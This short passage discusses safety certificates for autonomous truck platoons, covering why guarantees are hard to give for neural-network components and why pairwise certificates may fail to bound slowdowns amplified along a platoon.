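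Limits are harder to guarantee for learned components. A maker can measure a truck's brakes and state a limit with some confidence, but it has much less basis for guaranteeing that a neural network will detect every pedestrian. A condition such as "while the out-of-distribution detector raises no alarm" is only as reliable as the detector. Each software update may also invalidate the evidence, so the maker has to withdraw old certificates and issue new ones, perhaps every few weeks.

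Certificates between pairs of trucks can also fail to cover the behaviour of the whole line. Even if each following truck in a platoon of ten held a valid guarantee from the one ahead, a mild slowdown could still become more severe towards the back. To prevent that, the certificates would have to limit how much each truck may amplify a change in speed, and some member of the platoon would have to check the combined effect whenever a truck joined.
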